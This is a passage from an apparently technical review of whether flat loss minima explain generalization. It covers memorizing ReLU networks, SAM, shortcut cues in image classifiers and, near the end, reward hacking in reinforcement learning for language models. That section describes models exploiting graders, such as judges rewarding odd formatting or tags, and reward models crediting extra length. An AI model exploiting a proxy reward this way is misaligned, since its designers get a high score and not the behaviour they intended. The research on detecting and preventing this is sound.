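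They also proved that, away from the ends of the data, the gap between training error and error on new examples shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors. If the network also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for functions of this type.

The guarantee weakens near the ends of the input range because few examples lie beyond a kink there. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weight g is about 0.14 at the center and 0.0013 at 0.8, so the slope can change about a hundred times as much at a kink at 0.8 as at one in the center, for the same change after weighting by g.

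In an experiment with 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function, a network with 100 neurons learned a simple curve at a step size of 0.4 and began to fit the noise at 0.01. The larger steps pushed most of the network's kinks outside the range of the data. If the true function bends enough, too large a step size would also rule it out. The theorems don't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a low loss.

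### Confidence makes memorizing flat

The result depends on squared loss, but classifiers usually train on logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy. For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output f, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Qiao and Wang (2025) proved that with this loss, a network can fit any labels and be as flat as we like (*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*).

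Their construction gives every training example the correct sign with the same large output γ. The largest eigenvalue is then at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1) · e^(−γ)

For 100 examples, this expression is about 340 at γ = 5 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. The n² is still there, because the output has to bend as much as before. But a very confident network has almost no loss left to lose, so small changes in its output hardly matter, and the exponential factor wins. (Rising confidence can lower relative flatness during grokking for much the same reason.)

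In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at flat solutions that memorize, especially with larger datasets. Their partial explanation is that the gap between training and test loss goes to zero if the weights grow more slowly than the number of examples. Flatness then improves the convergence rate in the region where the correct label is uncertain. So flatness helps here only if something else, such as weight decay, keeps the network from becoming too confident.

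### Neurons that fire on few examples

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bending theorem to inputs of any dimension d, again with squared loss. A neuron now switches on across a plane instead of at a point. The theorem limits a sum over neurons in which the size of each neuron's weights is multiplied by a factor g. This factor contains the square of the share of examples on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on 1% of the examples can have very large weights and still add little to the sum.

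Such neurons can sit only at the two ends of the data in one dimension, but almost anywhere in many dimensions. For inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, g falls off roughly as (1 − t)^(d + 2), where t is the distance of the neuron's plane from the center. At t = 0.8 this is 0.008 in one dimension and 4 × 10⁻⁹ in ten. In ten dimensions, 89% of the ball also lies further than 0.8 from the center, and the number of separate caps that planes can slice off grows exponentially with d.

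A network can therefore divide its training set among many neurons, each with large weights and each affecting only a few examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. It lets the network fit the noise in the labels while the average loss stays flat, because no neuron affects much of the data.

Flat solutions still generalize if there is enough data, but the amount needed quickly becomes impractical as the input dimension d grows. Liang and colleagues proved that with n training examples, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d + 2)), and in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d + 1)). For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favors, earlier work gives a rate of n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The table shows the factor by which the dataset must grow to halve the gap at each of these rates.

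| Input dimension | Flat solutions, worst case: at least | Flat solutions: guaranteed to be enough | Small weights: guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.2 million | 16 |
| 50 | 47 million | 5 × 10^30 | 16 |

They also trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten-dimensional inputs. The labels were a linear function plus noise with variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue stayed near the limit of 2.2. Each neuron fired on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The network's squared error against the true function was 1.105, so it had learned essentially all of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the limit was 200 and the error was only 0.055.

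In five dimensions, larger steps even made shattering worse, increasing the share of neurons that fired on only a small part of the data. Gradient descent met the stricter limit on sharpness by making neurons fire less often rather than by shrinking their weights.

### The shape of the data

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked which datasets make shattering easy. The worst case is data on the surface of a sphere, where a plane can cut off any single point from all the others. They proved that for any distinct points on a sphere, with labels between −D and D, a network with at most one neuron per example can fit every label exactly with

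λ_max ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 1,000 examples labelled +1 or −1, this is 1.003. Gradient descent could settle at that network with any step size up to about 1.99, even if the labels were random.

Data that lie along a few lines or planes are much harder to shatter. A neuron's plane cuts a line at only one point, however many dimensions surround the line, so memorizing requires the network's function to bend a lot, which makes the minimum sharper. For data from a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the generalization gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m + 4)), and the dimension of the surrounding space doesn't affect the exponent.

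In an experiment in 50 dimensions with a noise variance of 1, a network trained on points from a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 relative to the true function, so it had memorized the noise. A second network, trained on points from 20 lines, ended with an error of 0.07, and many of its neurons fired on 10% to 40% of the data.

Real images fall somewhere in between. With 30,000 MNIST images as inputs, the network resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. With the same number of random Gaussian inputs and the same true function generating the labels, it soon fitted the noise. On MNIST, the errors were larger for outlying images, which a plane can separate from most of the others. So any protection the step size gives against wrong labels is probably weakest for unusual examples.

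### When the flattest solutions include memorizing ones

So far, "flat" has meant having sharpness below a limit. Whether the flattest solution generalizes depends on small details of the network, as Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*.

All their main results use the task from Harwani's example, where each input consists of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Their experiments used 100 training examples with d = 30. They trained with a version of SAM that processes one example at a time, because earlier theory suggests that this version minimizes the trace.

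| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, which lets its plane sit away from the origin. Without biases, every plane passes through the origin, so a neuron that fires on one input can't fire on the opposite one. Each neuron fires on close to half of all possible inputs and therefore can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest solutions for networks without biases have an error of at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

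A network with biases can memorize as in Harwani's example, using a separate neuron for each training example. The inputs are corners of a cube, so a plane can always cut off one from all the others. The network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. With 100 training examples out of 2^30 possible inputs, it fails on practically everything new.

To see why it is flat, suppose the neuron's output on its example is r. The output weight must then be 1/r in size. When a network fits its data exactly, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average squared length of the gradient of its output. For this network, the squared length is

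r² + (d + 1)/r²

The first term comes from the output weight and the second from the neuron's input weights and bias. The smallest possible value of their sum is 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30, which gives a trace of 22.3. Wen and colleagues proved that no network of this type can fit the labels with a smaller trace.

In the four-neuron network that follows the rule, exactly one neuron fires on each input, so the same calculation again gives a trace of 22.3. The two traces are equal, as in Harwani's example, and here they are also the lowest possible.

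In the experiments with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalized much worse, and SAM's test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. The same thing happened when a smooth activation function replaced the rectified units.

Batch normalization divides each neuron's output by its typical size across the training set. This multiplies the relative output by 10 for a neuron that fires on one example in 100, but only by 2 for a neuron that fires on a quarter of the examples. By a similar calculation, the trace is at least 40 for the network with one neuron per example, but can approach 8 for the four-neuron network. This agrees with the experiment, in which the four largest neurons that SAM learned depended almost entirely on the first two values.

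Layer normalization instead divides all the neurons' outputs on one example by their combined size. It doesn't penalize neurons for firing rarely, and Wen and colleagues proved that some of the flattest networks memorize. Yet SAM reached almost perfect test accuracy, even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights so that SAM couldn't lower the sharpness simply by making them larger. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to the rule, and they don't know what.

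### Stability can favor memorizing

The trace doesn't distinguish the two solutions to this task, but the 2/η limit depends on the largest eigenvalue, and by that measure the memorizing network is flatter, as in Harwani's example. Its largest eigenvalue is about 0.22, while the four-neuron network's is at least 3 because about 25 examples share each neuron. Gradient descent could settle at the memorizing network with a step size as large as 9, but at this four-neuron version of the rule only with a step size below about 0.67. A limit on sharpness would therefore exclude the intended rule before the memorizing network.

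This is also relevant to Harwani's explanation of why SAM speeds up grokking when combined with weight decay. Near a minimum, SAM behaves roughly as if each eigenvalue λ were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with SAM's radius. Harwani proved that for some range of weight sizes, gradient descent can stay at the memorizing network but SAM can't.

In the example from the previous section, the memorizing network's largest eigenvalue was 0.12. With a step size of 10, the limit is 0.2, so gradient descent stays at that solution. With γ = 10, SAM's effective value is 0.26, which is above the limit, so SAM leaves. But the largest eigenvalue of the rule-following network was at least 1, so neither method could stay there with that step size. The argument may explain why SAM leaves a memorizing solution sooner, but not why it then settles at the rule, which Harwani attributes to weight decay.

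### Random inputs instead of corners

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) gives a newer, positive result for two-layer networks without biases on Gaussian inputs, with as many examples as dimensions and labels that depend on only a few directions of the input. If the labels have little noise and the network can approximate the true function well, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes.

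They also described a class of bad solutions whose neurons point in the wrong directions. With ReLU units, the trace of these solutions is at least about √n times the smallest possible, where n is the number of training examples, even after the rescaling that reduces it most. With 10,000 examples, they are at least about 100 times sharper than the flattest solutions.

Vardhan and colleagues say the result extends to networks with biases. They think the counterexample of Wen and colleagues depends on inputs that are corners of a cube. The counterexample requires every example to be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all, which they consider unlikely for Gaussian inputs. But d random points in d dimensions almost always meet this requirement, just as any three points in a plane form a triangle unless they lie on a line. The memorizing construction therefore seems to work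 for Gaussian inputs too once neurons have biases, and the lack of biases is the more likely reason for the positive result.

### From two layers to large networks

These proofs refute the claim that the flattest solutions always generalize. Wen and colleagues also proved that the memorizing construction reaches the lowest possible trace in networks of any depth, provided the first layer has biases.

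However, training doesn't always find a flat memorizing solution when one exists. SAM didn't find one in the networks with layer normalization, and neither did gradient descent in Qiao and Wang's experiments. Gradient descent did find such solutions on the sphere and in the ten-dimensional example, so we can't tell from the proofs alone which outcome to expect in a large network.

The positive results are harder to extend, because they rely on full-batch gradient descent or on particular losses and input distributions. Large classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, for which flatness alone does not guarantee generalization even in one dimension. Depth is also a difficulty, because the later layers of a deep network take their inputs from earlier layers, and the shape of those inputs changes during training. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues ask whether normalization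 might make those inputs more like points on a sphere, and so easier to memorize.

The proofs suggest measuring how many examples each neuron in a large network fires on and how large its weights are. These measurements could help detect memorization, but probably not reliance on shortcut cues, because many examples share those cues.

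## Image classifiers offered several equally valid cues

The reasons for expecting memorizing solutions to be sharp don't apply to networks that follow a shortcut cue. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training data that several cues fit equally well, identified which cue ordinary training picked up, and compared the loss landscape around networks that followed each one. The landscape was generally flatter around networks that followed the cue training picked up, whether or not a designer would have wanted them to use it.

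### Training data that fit four rules

Their main dataset was DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added four colors. The nearly three million resulting images varied in shape, scale, orientation, color and position. For training, they picked three values each of shape, scale, orientation and color, and varied these only together. One class might be small red upright squares and another medium-sized green tilted ellipses.

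Four cues with three values each make 81 combinations, but the training data contain only three of them. A network that fits these three could label the other 78 in 3^78 ways, or about 10^37. Only four of those labellings follow a single cue throughout.

The researchers then tested each network on mismatched images. A network that gives a small green triangle the label of the small training objects is using scale, and one that gives it the label of the green objects is using color. They scored every network once for each cue. A network that uses only color scores 100% for color and 33.3% for each other cue, because each other cue agrees with color by chance a third of the time.

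The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer (which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other) ten times each, with different starting weights each time. All three scored near 100% for color. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance for the other cues. The ResNet20 also made some use of scale, less of shape, and least of orientation. When the researchers left color out of the matched cues, scale became the main cue.

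Training therefore found a coherent rule among the 10^37 labellings, and nearly always the same one, color. But nothing in the data marks color as the right rule. This result would count as protection against odd solutions if the goal were to sort objects by color, but anyone who wanted to sort them by shape would get a network that is wrong on two thirds of the combinations.

### The landscape around each cue

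Ordinary training on the matched data gives networks that use color. To get networks that use shape, scale or orientation, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20s on the full range of combinations, labelled by one of those cues. They trained the color networks on the full range as well, to keep the comparison fair. They then measured every network's loss on the matched data, which all four rules fit, so that the networks were compared in the same loss landscape, as the protection argument requires.

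In plots of the loss along two random directions, the color networks sat in wide, flat regions and the orientation networks in narrower valleys. The researchers also estimated the average curvature at weights w as

[average of L(w + εr) − L(w)] / ε²

using 100 random directions r of length 1 and several distances ε. Around the orientation networks the loss rose quickly. The other three cues had gentler surroundings.

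Measurements along random lines are weak evidence about volume, and these also use raw weight units. Networks like ResNet20 normally use batch normalization, which cancels the scale of the weights before it. Doubling those weights doesn't change the network's outputs but divides the curvature by four, so part of the gap between the color and orientation networks could come from a difference in weight size.

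To compare basins of attraction, the researchers shifted each network's weights by a random amount, trained it for 50 more passes on the matched data, and measured how large a shift made it end up using a different cue. The color networks returned to color even after large shifts. The others switched to color as the shifts grew, with the orientation networks switching at the smallest shifts and the shape networks at the largest. This doesn't match the order in which training used the cues, where scale came before shape. Evidence from basins of attraction is also partly circular, as in the early argument by Wu and colleagues.

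Scimeca and colleagues also connected pairs of networks by curved paths along which the loss on the matched data stays near zero. Along each path, the networks' answers switch from one cue to the other, usually once and abruptly. On the path from color to orientation, the networks kept using color until close to the orientation end. This suggests that color solutions are more abundant, but a single curve samples very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

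The paths show that the color and orientation networks lie in one low-loss region, with no barrier between them. Scherlis and Belrose preferred a version of the volume hypothesis in which volume affects only which of several separate basins training reaches. That version makes no prediction here, because the two networks are not in separate basins.

### Faces

The researchers repeated the experiment on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They used two classes per cue and again made the cues match in training. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. A network trained to sort faces by age might therefore sort them by ethnicity instead if the age groups in its training data differed in ethnicity.

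No single cue fully explained the networks' answers, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the photographs contain another, unlabelled cue. The networks may also have combined cues. For example, a network that took a majority vote among the three cues would fit the training data perfectly and score 75% for each cue.

The geometry was less clear than with the drawn shapes. In the plots, the solution based on ethnicity was only slightly flatter than the one based on age. By the curvature estimate, the gender solution had the steepest surroundings, although the networks relied on gender more than age. Ranking the cues by their basins of attraction did give the same order as ranking them by how much the networks used them, but after 50 passes the networks had not settled on a clear cue.

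### Complexity as an explanation

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the complexity of the cues. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier work had argued that if someone draws a network's weights at random, the probability p(f) of getting the function f obeys

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f, and a is positive. Every 1/a bits of extra complexity halve the upper limit on the probability.

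Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers used network size as a stand-in. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on the labels for each cue and looked for the smallest one whose training error fell below 1%.

| Cue | Weights needed to learn it | Rank by use in training | Rank by basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
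| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Complexity predicts the order of use perfectly, better than the basins of attraction do, but the complexity estimates are coarse. The first three counts rise about fourfold each time, roughly what doubling a network's width does, so the researchers may have tried few sizes in between. None of their networks learned orientation. An ordinary ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, so the orientation networks in the landscape experiments may not have fully learned their cue either, and some of their steepness could then come from an imperfect fit.

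The inequality gives an upper limit on how likely random weights are to produce a function, so a simple function may still be rare. The limit would be far too strong if applied to trained weights. If a were 1 and each weight counted as one bit, the limit for scale would be about 10^1,000 times lower than the limit for color, and a network that combined the two should be rarer still. Yet the ResNet20 made some use of scale in ordinary training.

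### A simple rule that leaves little room

A network can also fail to learn the intended rule when that rule is the simple one. In Huang and colleagues' ring task, red and blue points lie on concentric rings, and a circle separates the classes. With a wide gap between the two innermost rings, the network consistently found the circle. The researchers then narrowed the gap until the circle had to pass very close to every point on both rings. In the two runs they show, SGD found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points and stayed well away from the more numerous blue ones. The boundaries differed between the two runs.

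Huang and colleagues infer that the circle had become too sharp a solution for SGD to find. They base this on plots of the boundaries and did not measure the two minima. But the inference fits their poisoned networks, whose fragile boundaries also passed close to the training points.

A circle can be specified by just a center and a radius, so by any ordinary standard it is simpler than the boundaries SGD found. On the description-length account, however, precision also takes bits. If the gap becomes 1,000 times narrower, the radius needs about ten more bits. In a network, the position of the boundary depends on many weights at once. If 1,000 of them each needed ten more bits, the circle would need 10,000 more bits than before, which could easily exceed the total for a more irregular boundary with a wider margin.

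This is one way geometry can work against rules with exact thresholds, such as an age limit. The rule may take one line to write, but a network has to encode it very precisely if many training examples fall just on either side of the threshold.

### Cues that training learns quickly

Ease of learning could instead explain the same preferences. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images in which two cues identified the class. One was the overall distribution of dots, and the other was a code of three symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. A network trained on both cues scored 96% on images with only the dots and 33%, or chance, on images with only the symbols.

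The network would have done better with the symbols. Networks trained on symbols alone reached 100%, while the network trained on both cues reached 97.5% on new images containing both. But learning the symbols alone took about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training ends at whichever minimum takes fewer steps to reach. When they made the dots misleading in 23% of the images, the network began to use both cues, scoring 85% on symbols and 77% on dots.

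Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied how easy features were to learn separately from how reliable they were. Each example contained two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature at most that often. They made the shortcut easier to learn by amplifying it, or multiplying its contribution to the input by a constant. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less reliable. This bias grew with the number of layers, and linear networks showed little of it.

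For wide networks with one hidden layer of rectified units, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ measures how far apart its average values are in the two classes. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so by this rule the less reliable feature has more influence once its amplification is about 24% greater.

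They found similar effects in images. A ResNet18 relied too much on the larger of two objects, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color made them better at recognizing birds on mismatched backgrounds. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that such a preference arises in one simple task.

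Amplifying a cue can make it easier to learn while making its minimum sharper. In the earlier network with two weights and one training example, changing the input from 1 to α makes the squared loss (αw₁w₂ − 1)². The flattest minimum, where both weights are 1/√α, has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 4α. Raising α from 1 to 64 therefore makes this minimum 64 times sharper, yet gradient descent starting from small weights learns the amplified input about 64 times as fast. The squared weights at the minimum also become 64 times smaller, so its sharpness relative to the size of the weights stays the same.

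In this example, the network learns the amplified cue faster and can use it with smaller weights, but the resulting solutions are no flatter. Color in DSprites may have a similar advantage, since every pixel of an object shows its color, while its orientation depends on how the pixels are arranged. If so, the flatness around the color networks could be a side effect of color being easy to detect, rather than the reason training found them.

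### Flatness-seeking training as a remedy

Several experiments found that training methods designed to find flat regions help with the cue that networks otherwise neglect, though this doesn't always change the network's answers. If the cues that training prefers sit in flatter regions, these methods should instead make networks depend on those cues even more.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained networks on four datasets, each with two cues that were correlated in training. They then replaced each network's last layer and trained only the new layer to detect one cue, using data in which the two cues were unrelated. The new layer's error measures how well the network represents that cue. The table gives this error for whichever cue SGD represented less well.

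| Dataset | Harder cue | Error after SGD | Error after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits joined to photographs | Vehicle in the photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digits joined to clothing | Type of clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM did better in all four, though the differences for Waterbirds and clothing are within the variation between runs. It also represented the easier cue at least as well as SGD did.

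The network's task was to classify hair color in CelebA and bird type in Waterbirds, so in both datasets the intended cue was the easier one by this measure. Which cue counts as easier depends on the measure. Hermann and colleagues, for example, concluded that background is the more available cue in Waterbirds.

Springer and colleagues explain SAM's benefit without appealing to flatness. In a toy task, one feature was a simple line and the other a spiral, and either was enough to classify every example. The network's output was

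v_easy · Φ_easy + v_hard · Φ_hard

where each Φ is the network's internal signal for one feature and the v's are last-layer weights. SAM's uphill shift lowers the weight of a well-learned feature the most, because that feature has the strongest signal. Suppose both weights are 1, the signals for a correctly classified example are 4 and 1, and the shift has length 0.5. The weights become about 0.51 and 0.88, so the harder feature now counts 1.7 times as much as the easier one when SAM computes the update.

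As a result, examples that the network could already classify using the easy feature regain some influence on training, and the network takes larger steps in learning the hard feature. Adding either effect alone to SGD improved the representation of the spiral by a similar amount, and adding both reproduced SAM's whole advantage.

But a better internal representation doesn't mean the final classifier uses it. In the toy task, the ratio between the two real last-layer weights hardly changed as the researchers increased SAM's radius. This may explain an apparent conflict with *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025), which argues that SAM strengthens SGD's preference for simple solutions. In that paper, a simple solution is one that uses features shared across examples instead of quirks of individual ones. Most training examples share the shortcut cue, so the theory gives no reason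 to expect SAM to avoid it.

### Averaging weights

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, measured classifiers' answers on unfamiliar kinds of images. They used five image collections, each divided into several domains, such as the photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in PACS. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. Their method, SWAD, averages the weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss first stops improving and the point where it clearly rises. On PACS, the loss was flatter around the averaged weights than around weights from ordinary training, SAM or earlier forms of averaging.

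| Training method | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 43.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

SWAD helped on every collection. SAM's gain on PACS was not statistically significant in a separate comparison, although its networks were flatter on average than those from ordinary training. SAM did worse than ordinary training on TerraIncognita, a collection of wild animal photographs from cameras in different places, where the background is an obvious shortcut. When Springer and colleagues trained a new last layer on the unfamiliar domain, SAM beat SGD on PACS, for example by 90.8% to 89.3% on sketches. So SAM's networks seem to contain useful features that their original last layers don't fully use.

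Cha and colleagues also tested their method on images of ImageNet objects with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy improved from 8.7% to 11.8%, but the network still misclassified most of the images.

They support the method with a theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, it says roughly that

loss on the new domain < worst training loss within a radius γ of the weights + ½ · divergence + a sampling term

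The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of images in the old and new domains. If the domains have no images in common, it equals 2, and the right-hand side is at least 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, however flat the minimum is. This happens in DSprites, where mismatched images never occur in training. The theorem also assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain, but it does not identify which of several rules that fit the training data is the right one.

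### Large steps and examples that break the cue

A larger step size η also keeps training out of sharp minima, because it lowers the limit of 2/η on the largest eigenvalue. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large steps reduce reliance on shortcuts across many datasets and architectures. With a ResNet18, large steps did at least as well as an adaptive form of SAM. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained with large steps depended more on objects' outlines and less on backgrounds and textures.

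Their explanation, however, is about confidence. In most of their datasets, the shortcut fails on between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples. A network first learns the shortcut and gets those examples wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these mistakes, and the mistakes come to dominate the loss.

Suppose the shortcut fails on 2.5% of the examples, and the network's output favors the label the shortcut indicates by k. With logistic loss, the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. Training then pushes hard against the shortcut, but Barsbey and colleagues suggest that with small steps the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. They found that the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training strongly predicted accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

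This mechanism needs examples where the shortcut fails, so it can't help in a dataset like the matched DSprites, which has none. Of these remedies, only SAM's balancing effect has evidence from perfectly matched cues.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of exceptions in terms of description length. A simple shortcut has a short description but leaves some labels to be recorded separately, and that record gets longer as the dataset grows. The theory predicts that with more data, networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features once this shortens the record of labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In experiments on partly synthetic data, networks followed the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

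For instance, if a shortcut is right on 95% of examples, recording the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to state becomes the shorter description after about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right on every example, the perfect rule saves no bits on the labels and remains the longer description however much data of the same kind is added.

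## Language models that exploit their reward or misbehave more broadly than trained

For the image classifiers, several cues fit the training data equally well. An exploit has a further advantage if it scores higher than the intended behavior. This can happen when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, where a model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, another language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. None of these measures exactly what the designers want, so researchers call the score a proxy reward. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend.

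Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of some odd formatting. (A maximum of the reward is a minimum of the loss if the loss is the negative reward, so the earlier definitions of sharpness carry over.) Their argument has three steps:

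1. Penalizing large gradients steers training toward weights around which the proxy reward is flat.
2. If the proxy reward is flat in the weights, it also changes little when the model's actions change slightly. For a language model, an action is a whole response.
3. If similar actions get similar scores, the proxy reward is free of one kind of error.

### From flat weights to robust actions

The second step builds on *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025). In its opening example, an agent must cross a plane to reach a goal, and the shortest path runs through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The agent took that path after ordinary training, though a slight movement error there could cause a collision. When SAM was added to the training, the agent stayed farther from the obstacles.

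Lee and Yoon call a maximum flat with radius E if the expected reward stays the same for every shift of the weights of length up to E. Similarly, a policy (the rule by which a model chooses actions) is robust with radius Δ if the expected reward stays the same when its actions shift by up to Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the average action with respect to the weights, and ‖J‖ the largest factor by which it stretches any shift. They conclude that a flat maximum gives a robust policy, with

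Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + terms of order E²

This is an upper limit on Δ, but a guarantee of robustness needs a lower limit. Suppose an action has two components, and a weight shift of length 1 can change the first by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. Weight shifts of length up to E = 0.1 can then move the first component by 1 but the second by only 0.01, so the flat region doesn't show how the reward responds when the second component changes by 0.5. The guaranteed radius is 0.01, a hundredth of the limit in the formula. More generally, the reward is flat in the weights whenever the weights hardly affect the actions, regardless of the reward function.

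### From robust actions to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues relax the definition of flatness, so that the reward may fall by up to a small amount L̂ within the radius. They then look at pairs of actions that are at most δ apart but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. We can call these sharp pairs. Let Z be the random noise in the actions, D the radius within which the policy is robust, and β the fastest rate at which the slope of the proxy reward can change. They prove that

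chance of a sharp pair ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r)

r = (K/δ − G)/β

G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · (average of ‖Z‖)

For example, suppose the action is one-dimensional, β = 1, D = 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A sharp pair here is two actions at most 0.1 apart whose rewards differ by more than 0.06. If L̂ is 0.02, then G is 0.28 and r is 0.32, so at most about 0.3% of pairs are sharp. If L̂ is 0.1, G rises to 0.68, which is more than K/δ = 0.6, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

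The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. A sharp pair must then involve an error in the proxy reward, because two such similar actions can't really differ so much in value. Ackermann and colleagues measure the error by the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair of responses is

−log σ(proxy reward of the preferred response − proxy reward of the other)

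where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They prove that the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · (chance of a sharp pair)

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.2, a policy that produces sharp pairs 10% of the time has an excess loss of at least 0.022.

Language models don't satisfy these assumptions well. The proof covers policies that choose an average action and add Gaussian noise, as a robot controller might, but a language model picks from a discrete list of tokens. The proof also requires the true reward to be smooth under some measure of distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using closeness in meaning, though they concede that in mathematics one could argue that only a unique correct answer deserves any reward. The proxy reward must be smooth too, which rules out a judge that gives full marks as soon as a certain tag appears, even though exploiting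 such a judge is close to the kind of hack they want to explain.

The last inequality is also only a lower bound. Making sharp pairs rarer reduces that bound, but the proxy reward can be wrong for other reasons. For example, if a reward model gives slightly too much credit for every extra sentence, a language model can keep raising its reward by writing longer responses, without ever producing a sharp pair.

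### Penalizing the gradient

At an exact maximum, the gradient is zero whether the maximum is sharp or flat, so the size of the gradient isn't itself a measure of sharpness. Penalizing it still discourages sharp maxima, because the gradient grows quickly with distance from them. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss at the current weights w, and g₂ the gradient at w + εg₁, a short distance uphill. Gradient regularization replaces g₁ in each update with

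g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a direction with curvature λ, this acts as if the curvature were λ(1 + γλ), which is also roughly how SAM acts near a minimum. With γ = 0.001, it doubles a curvature of 1,000 but raises a curvature of 10 by only 1%.

Ackermann and colleagues set both γ and ε to 0.001 in their experiments on math problems, which reduces the formula to g₂, the gradient at the shifted weights. This is a SAM step, except that the length of the shift varies with the size of the gradient, so those experiments in effect test whether SAM prevents reward hacking. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) later used SAM in reinforcement learning for language models to stop training from concentrating a model's probability on too few responses.

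### Sharpness during summarization

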